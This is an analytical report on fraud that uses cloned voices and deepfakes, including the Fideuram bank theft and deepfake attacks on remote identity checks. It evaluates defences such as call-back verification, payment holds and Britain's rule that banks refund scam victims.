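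Many of these callers target a company's IT help desk. The attacker poses as an employee who has lost a phone and asks the desk to reset the login. Strong passwords and passkeys don't help if the desk will register a new device for anyone who calls. The more firmly an employer ties logins to devices, the more it depends on the people who replace lost ones. CyberScoop links these attacks to a criminal community that includes the group Scattered Spider. Rozema and Davis cite estimates that the group's campaigns in 2022 and 2023 compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations and cost the casino company MGM Resorts about $100 million.

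Other attackers wait until the employee has logged in. A website gives the browser a session cookie so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page, and anyone who steals the cookie can use the account. Attackers also steal tokens that let one business application use another on an employee's behalf. Kutscher describes break-ins at software suppliers in which attackers got tokens that let them into the systems of the suppliers' customers. SpyCloud, a security company, says in a summary of Verizon's 2026 breach report that multi-factor authentication protects only the login. Employers can limit the damage by giving each account and application access only to what it needs, which reduces the attacker's reward rather than increasing the effort an attack takes.

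Verizon's own figures for November 2024 to October 2025 also show a move away from stolen logins as the way in. Verizon (2026) reports that 31 per cent of breaches began with a software flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) gives the share for stolen credentials as 13 per cent. However, attackers used credentials at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, according to Passwork, which sells password software. Attackers often use stolen logins only after they are inside.

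Attackers' growing use of software flaws is not clear evidence of displacement from phishing. Finding and using a flaw takes different skills from deceiving an employee, and Verizon links the rise partly to AI. Phone calls are a more natural substitute for phishing emails, and SpyCloud reports that phishing by text and voice succeeds 40 per cent more often than by email.

Mandiant thinks AI played only a small part in the break-ins of 2025. Kutscher attributes the vast majority to ordinary human and organisational failures rather than directly to AI. Both companies' data stop before the stronger models of 2026. Kutscher also told CyberScoop that voice attacks take more time and require skill at impersonation, so defences that pushed attackers from email to the phone increased their effort. AI could remove much of that extra effort by supplying the voice and the conversation.

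Mandiant advises employers to teach help-desk staff to recognise live voice attacks and unauthorised requests to reset a login. Training has done little to reduce clicks on phishing emails, so a fixed procedure is probably safer than relying on recognition. The desk can refuse to reset a login until it has called the employee back on the number in the staff directory. A caller with a perfect copy of the employee's voice would still fail that check, unless they also controlled the employee's phone.

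## The cloned-voice theft from Fideuram in 2026

Calling back on a listed number protects payments as well as logins. In February 2026 offenders took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, after the chairman trusted a familiar voice on the phone. They did not need to hack any computer system, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

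The theft stayed secret until 25 September, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera reported it. Most other Italian accounts follow Corriere's. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment to Reuters.

### How the offenders got the money

Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent transfers so that Intesa would not miss a deal abroad, and said the money had to go through Fideuram's treasury for technical reasons. The request was for nearly €100 million, which Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) describes as normal for such a deal. Fideuram manages about €450 billion.

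Molesini then took a call from someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, a lawyer he knew who runs A&O Shearman's Italian practice. The real Nastasi was not involved. Reuters' sources say the callers used AI to copy his voice. The published accounts do not explain how anyone established this, and a skilled mimic might have imitated him without AI.

Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the names and account details of companies. On the chairman's instruction, the finance director sent the money, mostly to China and Hong Kong. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) says this took a few hours, whereas La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February.

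Fideuram's internal controls then raised the alarm, and the bank contacted banks abroad. A Chinese bank blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Milan prosecutors, working with magistrates in Lisbon, found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank, and a judge ordered its seizure in May. The offenders turned much of the rest into cryptocurrency.

Prosecutors have named one suspect, but Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports that the identity may be fictitious. Molesini is not under investigation. He resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

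### How much Fideuram lost

Reuters' sources put the recovered money at about €53 million and the missing money at about €36 million, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. A day later, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gave €59 million recovered and €36 million missing, which adds up to the full €95 million. However, it itemises only the €13 million recovered in Portugal and "more than" €40 million in China, so the €59 million may have been calculated by subtracting the missing money from the total.

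Other reports put the loss higher. La Stampa gives €39.5 million. Il Fatto Quotidiano, excerpted in Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026), gives €39 million and describes a five-page court order setting out the case. Fideuram's accounts for the first half of 2026 include €38 million of charges unrelated to ordinary business, up from zero a year earlier. La Verità links these charges to the fraud, according to Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram* (2026).

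The loss was therefore probably between €38 million and €40 million. If it was €39.5 million, the bank and prosecutors recovered €55.5 million, which fits the itemised sums if the Chinese bank returned €42.5 million. The €36 million figure may cover only the untraced money. Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026), quoting Corriere, reports that investigators followed €4 million through Malta, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and a Canadian money-transfer platform to two Bitcoin wallets. That €4 million would roughly account for the gap between €36 million and the estimated loss, though none of these reports makes the connection.

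The bank and prosecutors recovered about 58 per cent of the money, a high share, but the offenders still kept almost €40 million. Even a 99 per cent recovery rate would have left them nearly €1 million, so a bank also has to lower the chance that such a fraud succeeds.

### Where a check could have blocked it

The crime script shows the points at which Fideuram had a chance to stop the theft. The table lists only possible measures, because the bank has not said which controls it had in place.

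| Step | What the offenders did | What could have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a false identity | Copied a lawyer's voice and his firm's emails | Limits on voice-cloning products, and checks on the sender's email domain |
| Make contact | Sent a WhatsApp message as the chief executive | A rule that nobody acts on payment requests made outside the bank's own systems |
| Persuade | Had the "lawyer" confirm the request | A call to Messina on a number the bank already had |
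| Get the payment approved | Relied on the chairman to instruct the finance director | A second approver who checks separately and whom the chairman cannot overrule |
| Receive the money | Used accounts abroad | A low limit on first payments to a new payee, and a delay before release |
| Launder it | Moved it between countries and into cryptocurrency | A fast alert to the receiving banks, which recovered more than half |

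Only the alert is known to have worked. The message, the call and the emails seemed to confirm one another, but the offenders had supplied all three. Suppose Molesini had thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the message was fake. A confirming call would not have lowered that chance if an impostor could always arrange one. Now suppose he had rung Messina on a number he already had, and that offenders can take over such a line in one case out of 100. A confirmation would then have cut the chance to about one in 900. This illustrative calculation shows why out-of-band verification is more useful than any number of confirmations that the requester arranges.

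A familiar voice used to be good evidence because few impostors could imitate it. Cloning has removed much of that value, and has also weakened any check that relies on recognising a voice or a face, including listening for an odd accent, asking for a video call, and using software that looks for signs of a fake. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, cites a meta-analysis in which people identified deepfakes correctly about 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That average does not show how well Molesini could have judged the voice of a man he knew, though knowing the man did not help him.

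The other checks in the table work no matter how good the cloned voice is. Calling back still involves a conversation, but the number dialled identifies the speaker. A limit on new payees does not depend on anyone's judgement of the caller.

A second approver adds little protection if they rely on the first one's judgment. Two people at Fideuram handled the payments, but the finance director acted on the chairman's word, and the press accounts mention no separate check. If each of two approvers has a 20 per cent chance of believing a fake request and they judge it independently, both will believe it 4 per cent of the time. If the second simply relies on the first, the figure stays at 20 per cent. The second person therefore needs their own way to verify the request, and protection from pressure by a senior colleague who sincerely believes the deal will collapse by evening.

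With a €2 million limit on the first payment to any new payee, the offenders would have needed 48 accounts to receive €95 million. Sky TG24 says the alarm came shortly after the transfers, so a one-day hold might also have caught most of the money, if the alarm did not depend on the money having left. Both measures slow down honest deals, some of them urgent. Consumer banks face a similar trade-off when they hold a customer's payment, but a bank's treasury can reduce it by verifying regular partners' accounts in advance.

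Ashraf predicts that offenders will respond to call-backs by intercepting them and answering in a cloned voice, which would be tactical displacement. This is possible, but the offender would first have to take over a phone line or plant a false number in the company's directory, which is more work than copying a voice from a recorded interview. The prediction is one of four hypotheses in the paper, and Ashraf has not yet tested any of them.

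### Arup, Moratti and a call that failed

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup sent offenders about HK$200 million (US$25 million). Il Post reports that the first message, about a confidential transaction, made the employee suspicious. A video call then seemed to show the company's finance chief and other colleagues confirming it. According to Ashraf, the offenders had built the call from pre-recorded deepfakes.

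The Arup employee was rightly suspicious but was reassured by a meeting the offenders had set up. CNN reported at the time that the fraud came to light when the employee later checked with head office. Checking before paying would have prevented it, and asking an unexpected question might have too, because a recording cannot answer one. Scammers in Singapore have since used deepfakes in live calls, so this weakness is disappearing.

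In 2025 offenders copied the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked the businessman Massimo Moratti, a former president of the football club Inter, for money to free two fictitious hostages in the Middle East. Reuters reports that he sent nearly €1 million abroad, and prosecutors later recovered almost all of it. Moratti had no finance department to check the payment, and payee limits and second approvers are rare in private life, so a call to the ministry was the most practical check available to him.

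Fraudsters managed thefts like these before voice cloning was cheap. Il Giornale lists an €18 million loss at the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont. The Economic Times of India reported in 2019 that fraudsters had held conference calls with the head of the group's Indian business, in which people played the chief executive and a lawyer based in Switzerland, and that the money went to Hong Kong. The Fideuram theft was almost the same, including the lawyer. AI probably helped the Fideuram offenders mainly by letting them imitate someone the victim knew personally, which an actor would find difficult.

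A very similar approach failed at the carmaker Ferrari in July 2024. According to Bloomberg, an executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and then a call in a good imitation of his voice. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

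The executive became suspicious because of how the caller sounded, and confirmed his suspicion by asking a question. A better clone might not have made him suspicious, which is a reason to make such questions routine for large payments. The question worked because the answer was private, but an offender who had already broken into either man's messages might have known the title. In that case, only verification through a separate channel would have helped.

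### When the voice belongs to a relative

Offenders also use cloned voices against families. A parent or grandparent hears what sounds like a relative crying on the phone, and then someone else takes over, claiming to be a lawyer, police officer or kidnapper, and demands money at once. The clone has to be convincing for only a few seconds, because the second person does the persuading in their own voice. Much older versions of the scam worked without AI because frightened victims mistook a stranger's sobbing for a relative's.

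Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, described such a call to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023. She heard a voice she took for her 15-year-old daughter's, and a man demanded $1 million, then $50,000. While she kept him talking, other mothers who were with her called the emergency services and her husband, who confirmed that the girl was safe. Nobody has proved that AI produced the voice, but the call to her husband exposed the deception regardless.

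DeStefano was lucky to have other people and other phones in the room. Someone alone with one phone has to hang up before calling anyone else, which is hard to do if a child seems to be in danger. Intesa Sanpaolo's *La truffa dei fondi da salvare* likewise tells customers who get fake bank calls to distrust urgency, end the call, and contact the bank or someone they trust.

Families can also agree on a safe word, as the FBI advised in December 2024. A safe word needs no second phone, and it works when the relative has no signal. But the evidence for it is thin, and the nearest measurement comes from research on website security questions. Joseph Bonneau and colleagues at Google found in 2015 that 40 per cent of their English-speaking American users could not recall their answers when they needed them. A family that practised a single word would probably do better, though fear would make it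 harder to remember.

A safe word can also leak. An offender could call a teenager in the grandmother's cloned voice and ask for the word. The person who receives a request for money should therefore ask for the word and never offer it. A relative in real trouble may also forget it, so a wrong answer should lead to a call-back, not a refusal.

The case for call-backs rests mainly on logic and anecdotes like these. A large company could test them much as UC San Diego Health tested phishing training. It would give a random half of its staff a strict call-back rule, send everyone simulated payment requests in a cloned voice, and compare how many in each half approved the payment.

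### Why news reports cannot show how often a check works

News reports cannot replace such a test, because only some frauds are reported. The Fideuram theft stayed secret for seven months, although it had cost the chairman's bank tens of millions of euros. A day after it became public, il Giornale reported two more Milan investigations into cloned-voice frauds on banks. In one, a manager had authorised about €24 million in May, and in the other, a smaller bank had lost about €2 million. Prosecutors had recovered part of the money in both cases and found no link between the three investigations. La Stampa names the other two victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank.

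Companies have even less reason to announce an attempt that failed. CERTFin, the Italian financial sector's cybersecurity body, found that banks blocked the great majority of suspicious transfers in 2023. The banks' own transaction monitoring was the leading source of alerts, accounting for 53 per cent of them for retail customers and 37 per cent for companies. Hardly any of those blocked transfers became news. The failed attempt on Ferrari did because a famous company and a question about a book made a good story.

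The cases that do become public are also unusually large. Italy's cybercrime police recorded just over €269 million in online fraud in 2025, according to the country's financial intelligence unit, UIF (2026). The Fideuram transfers alone would amount to more than a third of that. In the same year, banks and others sent UIF more than 30,000 reports of suspicious transactions linked to fraud, up from about 9,000 in 2021.

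This selection can mislead readers about whether a safeguard works. Suppose offenders make 1,000 attempts, 900 against companies with a call-back rule and 100 against companies without one. If 2 per cent of the attempts succeed against the first group and 20 per cent against the second, there are 18 victims with the rule and 20 without. If newspapers reported every success and no failures, nearly half the victims they reported would have had a call-back rule. A reader might conclude that the rule was useless, even though it had cut the risk tenfold.

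Ashraf proposes to build a database of incidents and code each one for the channels used, the time pressure and the way verification failed. One hypothesis is that intercepted call-backs will make up a growing share of incidents. That share would rise even if offenders intercepted no more calls than before, because call-backs would prevent simpler frauds that would otherwise enter the database. To tell whether interception is increasing or simpler frauds are declining, researchers need to count failed attempts as well. Banks are well placed to do this, since they could log every payment request that a call-back exposed as false and compare that total with the number of false requests they paid.

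## Deepfakes in remote identity checks

Almost every fraud described so far needs an account to receive the money. The name on that account is often the first lead police have, so banks check who is opening one. Many banks now check identity entirely through the applicant's phone, and deepfakes can defeat the check.

### Opening an account from a phone

A typical remote check has four steps:

1. The applicant photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed details with the machine-readable code.
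2. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video, and software compares the face with the photo on the document.
3. A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. An active check asks for a movement, such as a turn of the head. A passive check looks for signs of a photo, screen or mask without asking for anything.
4. The bank compares the applicant's details with official or commercial records and opens the account if they match.

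Criminals want such accounts mainly to receive stolen money and pass it on. They could use a money mule instead, but a mule expects a fee and may talk to the police or keep the money. An account in a stranger's name leads police to someone who knows nothing about the fraud.

In March 2026, prosecutors told an Amsterdam court that a man had opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO with doctored images of his own face. According to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), some of the identity documents came from social media. Others came from people who had answered an advert for a flat and sent a copy of their ID when asked. The man said he knew nothing about the deepfakes.

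The court sentenced him in June to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended. By then the count was 47 accounts. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that criminals used them for bank helpdesk fraud, in which a caller poses as the victim's bank. iProov (2026), which sells identity checks, says security cameras had filmed him paying large sums of cash into the accounts.

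A man convicted of defrauding ABN AMRO with deepfakes had been opening accounts for months when one application paired a woman's ID with a man's face, and the bank began to investigate. The court ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026), or about €280 per account. If that is close to the bank's own loss, ABN AMRO had little money at stake in each account, because the victims of the related helpdesk fraud bore the other losses.

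### From the camera to the video stream

In a presentation attack, an offender shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, the offender bypasses the camera and feeds video straight into the bank's checking system. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes how software can do this by imitating a real camera.

Engineers designed liveness checks to catch presentation attacks, such as a photo or screen held up to the camera. A photo is flat and still, and a filmed screen shows glare and a pixel pattern. Injected video has none of these flaws, and Security Magazine points out that checks at the camera may never run on it.

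Active liveness checks used to stop recorded video because an offender couldn't know which movement the bank would request. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) considers an offender who has only the photo from a victim's document and uses software to generate the victim's moving face in real time. When the bank asks him to turn his head, the false face turns too. The same fake passes both the face match and the liveness check, so passing one does not confirm the result of the other.

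The move from fake photos to injected video looks like tactical displacement, since liveness checks blocked the photos. But face-swapping software also became cheap and convincing in the same years, so some offenders might have switched anyway. Many published figures on these attacks come from companies that sell identity checks.

One such company, Entrust, reports that deepfake detections rose 165 per cent in a year, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026). Detections can rise because offenders try more often, the software improves, or the company checks more people. The count also excludes deepfakes that went undetected.

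Governments have less to gain from alarming banks, but their warnings tend to describe methods without giving figures. On 10 June 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, warned that offenders approach people on social media, job portals and dating sites and persuade them to join a video call. The offenders record the person blinking, speaking and turning their head, then use AI to make a replica that can pass a bank's checks. The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026) reports that the centre advised banks to add deepfake detection.

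CyberSec24 notes that criminals sometimes replay genuine stolen video, which a deepfake detector would miss because it contains nothing artificial. Asking the customer for an unexpected movement can still expose a replay, so banks have reason to keep these active checks even though live deepfakes can pass them.

### What identity standards require

The American standard, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), states that every type of remote identity check is in some way vulnerable to injected and forged media. It applies to the US government's online services, and other organisations can adopt it. Providers must look for virtual cameras, software imitating a phone, and phones whose owners have removed the built-in restrictions. They must also analyse all submitted images and video for signs of forgery. Staff who run live video checks must make random requests, such as asking the applicant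 to move an object in front of their face.

The standard also limits how often some of these checks may fail.

| Check | Fakes or wrong people it may accept | Genuine applicants it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Document software | 10% | 10% |
| Face match | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Detecting a fake shown to the camera | Under 7% | No limit |
| Detecting injected or forged media | No limit | No limit |

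The face-match limit concerns strangers who happen to look alike, so although it looks strict, it offers little protection against a face that software has built from the photo on the document. Providers must measure their error rates for injected and forged media and share the rate of missed fakes with client organisations that ask for it, but there is no maximum rate they must stay under.

Europe's standard for companies that issue digital certificates requires independent tests of how well they detect injected video, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). The test method includes genuine users, so it can reveal false alarms. The paper also explores using phone movement as an additional signal. A handheld phone moves slightly during a selfie, whereas a phone on a stand or a simulated phone may register no movement or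 the wrong kind. The researchers tried this only on stand-ins for real attacks and say it was not a full test.

The offender controls the device that supplies both the motion data and the video, and could falsify either. NIST therefore also recommends that providers authenticate the camera or verify that the device is genuine. If this worked, offenders would have to return to showing fakes to a real camera, and liveness checks are better at catching those.

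### How well people and software spot fakes

People do little better than guessing at detecting deepfakes, according to the meta-analysis that Ashraf cites. Matching an unfamiliar face is hard even without AI. In a 2014 study by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers compared photos with the people in front of them and accepted 14 per cent of the photos that showed someone else.

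Detection software does well on the collections of fakes used to develop it, but much worse on fakes people encounter in everyday life. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on material that had circulated on social media or that people had submitted to a detection service in 2024. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

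The AUC of open-source detectors was lower than on earlier test collections, by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Halving a near-perfect AUC brings it to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but did not match trained forensic analysts.

An AUC does not give a false-alarm rate, so a detector with a respectable AUC can still be useless to a bank. Suppose the suspicion scores of fake and genuine videos follow bell curves of equal width. If a detector with an AUC of 0.80 may flag only 1 per cent of genuine customers, it will catch about 13 per cent of fakes. To catch 95 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, it would need an AUC of about 0.998.

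Unlike someone judging a clip from social media, a bank controls the app, can ask the customer to move, and can compare the face on camera with the photo on the identity document. *Robust Deepfake Detection* uses that photo as a reference for its detector. But offenders can keep testing new fakes on the bank until one works.

*Deepfake Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* applies situational crime prevention to this problem and concludes that better detection deters criminals by raising their risk of being caught. Its test used a set of deepfake images and videos, which can show whether a tool recognises a fake but not whether detection deters offenders. If a bank only refuses a suspicious application, it also adds little risk, because the offender loses a few minutes and can apply again under another name.

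### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 100 are fake. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine applications. It flags 95 fake applications and 999 genuine ones, so only 8.7 per cent of the flagged applications are fake.

In general, if b is the share of applications that are fake, s the share of fakes the detector catches and f the share of genuine applications it flags, then the share of flagged applications that are fake is

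s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Because b is small, the false-alarm rate f matters much more than s.

| Illustrative case | Fakes flagged | Genuine customers flagged | Share of flagged that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Detector catches 99% of fakes | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 applications are fake, not 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |

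If the bank rejected everyone the detector flagged, it would turn away more than ten honest people for each criminal. The detector is still useful if the bank checks flagged applicants again instead. At ten minutes per application, the second checks would take about 182 hours and find 95 fakes, or just under two hours for each. Two hours of staff time costs little compared with what a victim of helpdesk fraud can lose. The second checks would also add little to the bank's existing work, since document software that just met NIST's limit would reject 9,990 of the same genuine applicants.

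The second check has to be stronger than the one that flagged the customer. A reviewer who only looks at the video again will often be wrong. If the bank instead lets flagged customers pass by uploading a utility bill, offenders will try to get flagged.

Remote identity checks are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). The checks took place over live video, and his face-changing software briefly failed and showed his real face. If a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 38 times has an 86 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

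Banks can make repeated attempts harder by linking them. NIST recommends detecting when the same device is used for more than one application, and allows providers to search for the same face under other names. Such a search might have exposed the man in Amsterdam early, since he made dozens of fakes from his own face, though the doctoring may have changed it too much to match. The Spanish suspect allegedly had more than 320 phone lines across 24 devices, which would have made his attempts harder to link.

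### Documents with a digital signature

Better image generators make detection harder, but they do not help anyone forge a digital signature. As long as the cryptography holds, that takes the issuer's secret key. Most modern passports have a chip with the holder's details and photo, signed by the issuing state. A bank can use it as follows:

1. The applicant holds the passport against a phone, which reads the chip.
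2. The bank's software checks the signature with the state's public key. If anyone has altered the name or photo, the check fails.
3. On many passports, the chip also proves that it is not a copy, using a secret key as a payment card's chip does.
4. The bank compares the applicant's face with the signed photo.

A photo of somebody's ID cannot pass this check, so the replies to a fake flat advert would not have been enough to open an account at ABN AMRO. But the signature does not show who is holding the passport, and a deepfake can still fool the face comparison in the last step. The offender would need both the physical document and a convincing fake face.

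Some criminals get hold of physical documents, which they can use without AI. *Seven arrested over stolen ID bank fraud* (Barna News, December 2026) described a group that, according to police, used stolen IDs and lookalikes of their owners to withdraw money from bank accounts. The losses came to €48,239, or about €6,900 for each person arrested. This method requires a stolen document and a suitable lookalike for each victim, so it is much harder to scale up than deepfakes.

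Digital identity wallets could remove the selfie. The holder unlocks an app and sends the bank a signed proof of identity. EU law requires member states to offer such a wallet by the end of 2026, and NIST added wallets to the latest revision of its guidelines.

With a wallet, the critical check happens when the state or a company issues the identity. The Spanish suspect was already targeting this stage when he applied to a company that issues digital certificates, which people in Spain use to identify themselves online and sign documents with legal force. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) places the arrest in Murcia. A fraudulent certificate could be worth more than a bank account because many organisations accept it. An issuer therefore has more reason than a bank to insist on reading a passport chip or seeing the applicant in person.

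Banks and issuers cannot rely on chips alone, because some people have no passport or no suitable phone. NIST lists homeless people, older people and victims of identity theft among those who may need help to prove who they are. Trained branch staff can serve them, at a higher cost per customer, and an offender using that route has to turn up in person.

Signed identity also does not stop mules, people who open accounts in their own names and hand them to criminals. But if it blocked accounts in strangers' names, offenders would have to go back to recruiting mules, who cost money and whom the police can find and prosecute.

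## Britain's rule that banks refund tricked customers

The bank where a money mule holds an account is well placed to notice when strangers' savings arrive and leave within minutes. Until recently, British banks had little financial reason to look, because if a scammer tricked someone into sending money to a mule, the victim or the victim's bank bore the loss. Since 7 October 2024, the bank that receives the money has had to pay half of the victim's refund.

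### What the rule covers

The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks, made the rule for Faster Payments, the network that carries most bank transfers almost instantly. The Bank of England made similar rules for CHAPS, which people use for large same-day payments such as house purchases. Both protect individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff. A claim works like this:

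1. The victim reports the scam to their own bank within 13 months of the last payment.
2. That bank alerts the receiving bank within two hours.
3. The victim's bank decides the claim and pays the refund within five business days. It can pause the clock to ask questions, but must close the claim within 35 business days.
4. The receiving bank pays back half.

Refunds are limited to £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, more than 99 per cent of refundable claims fall below the limit.

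A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning or failing to report the scam promptly. It cannot use this exception, or deduct the £100, if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to avoid the scam. The rule also does not cover transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between a customer's own accounts or disputes with genuine sellers. It would not have covered the Fideuram theft, because the victim was too large and most of the money went abroad.

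Before the new rule, many large banks refunded victims under a voluntary code dating from 2019. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68 per cent of their customers' losses, while other firms refunded 17 per cent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims had recovered £316 million under the new rule by the end of March 2026, or 88 per cent of the losses it covers.

### Why a refund leaves the scammer no poorer

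In the profit model, only money that banks block or recover reduces the scammer's reward, so a refund alone does not change it. Under the rule, banks have recovered about 16 per cent of the value of refundable claims from the receiving accounts. With the earlier illustrative figures, recovering that share cuts the scammer's profit from $4.50 to $3.70 per attempt. Frontier Economics has no recovery figures from before the rule, so it cannot tell whether banks have become better at tracing money.

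Making banks pay refunds can indirectly reduce the reward for fraud. Suppose a bank could spend £1 million a year on monitoring and keep £3 million of stolen money out of its customers' accounts. Before the rule, this would have saved the bank nothing in refunds. Now it could save up to £1.5 million, so the monitoring could pay for itself.

The rule's effect on the bank that sends the money depends on whether that bank used to refund customers. A bank that refused refunds now bears half of each covered loss. A bank that refunded nearly everyone now bears half instead of almost all, so it has less to gain from stopping outgoing fraud.

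Banks' responses largely fit these incentives. Frontier Economics collected 23 firms' accounts of what they had done since April 2023. Six of the 12 that had stayed outside the voluntary code had introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 that had followed its approach. One firm outside the code said its chief executive had led a review of fraud controls and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Firms also gave other reasons, including customer trust and more sophisticated scams.

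### Checking the payee's name

Britain's name-checking service, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. If they differ, the customer sees a warning before paying. The largest banks began using it in 2020, and the regulator has since extended it to about 99 per cent of Faster Payments.

A name check helps when the victim thinks the money is going to someone else, such as a solicitor whose emails a scammer has altered. It does little when the victim wants to pay the scammer, for example for a fake investment. The change in losses is consistent with this. According to UK Finance, losses to scams that divert money from a genuine payee fell from £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025, while losses to scams in which the payee was dishonest from the start rose from about £200 million to £437 million.

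Losses from diverted payments rose to £284 million in 2021, when the largest banks already had the check, so the timing does not clearly show that the check reduced losses. Banks have also added other controls since then, and nobody has separated their effects from the check's.

Scammers can get around a name check by telling victims to expect a mismatch. They could also use a customer's stolen ID and a deepfake to open an account in the customer's name, so that the names match. A caller posing as the bank would then ask the customer to move savings to this "safe" account.

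### Holding a payment

Since 30 October 2024, a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days. Previously it had to complete the payment by the end of the next business day. The extra time lets staff call the customer and investigate.

Scams are so rare among payments that a bank has to choose carefully which ones to hold. Frontier Economics counted about 90 scam payments per million Faster Payments after the rule began, down from 122. A system that caught 95 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest payments would stop about 117 honest payments for each scam it stopped. Banks face the same problem with deepfake detectors, but scam payments are even rarer than the fake applications in that example.

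Eight firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds or pauses for risky outgoing payments. None of the results Frontier reports isolates the effect of a hold. One firm that introduced holds said its losses were about half its forecast, but it had added new detection models and warnings at the same time. Another firm more than tripled its weekly fraud alerts and nearly tripled the value of fraud it prevented, so each alert stopped slightly less money on average than before.

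The success of a hold also depends on whether the bank can persuade the victim not to pay. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that this can take several calls, sometimes lasting hours, and that some customers still insist on paying. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe they are being scammed.

### Warnings in the app

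About 15 of the firms changed their warnings, and many now base them on the type of scam and the customer's risk instead of the size of the payment. Some have tested different designs, but the evaluation gives no results from those tests.

The most impressive figure comes from a bank whose app shows customers whether the bank is really calling them, much like the notification that Singapore's banks use. The bank introduced this feature in 2024, along with rules to detect payments typical of bank impersonation, and reports of scammers impersonating it have since fallen by more than 70 per cent. Nationally, police and bank impersonation cases fell by 43 per cent between 2023 and 2025, so part of the drop would probably have happened anyway. Some scammers may also have switched to impersonating other banks.

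Warnings work less well against investment and romance scams. UK Finance says that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings. These scams also often begin with small payments that look normal.

### How the evaluation reached £73 million

Frontier Economics published its evaluation in July 2026. It used data from firms that handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments, along with surveys and 25 interviews. It dated each scam by when the victim paid and counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so that it could compare recent payments with older ones that victims had had more time to report.

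It then fitted this model to the monthly totals:

monthly losses = a + b₁ × T + b₂ × P + summer adjustments

T is 1 from January to September 2024, when banks were preparing for the rule, and 0 otherwise. P is 1 from October 2024 to September 2025, the first year of the rule, and 0 otherwise. The baseline, a, is the average monthly loss from April to December 2023, adjusted for the rise in scams each summer. The estimate of b₂ was −£6.1 million a month, a fall of 21 per cent, or £73 million a year.

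The result is fairly stable. Changing the dates of the preparation period moves the monthly fall to between £5.5 million and £7.0 million, and leaving out the summer adjustments raises it to £7.7 million. However, the banks supplied their data in December 2025, so fraudulent payments from July to September had had less than six months to come to light. If a tenth of the losses for those three months was still missing from the data, the fall would be about 19 per cent instead of 21.

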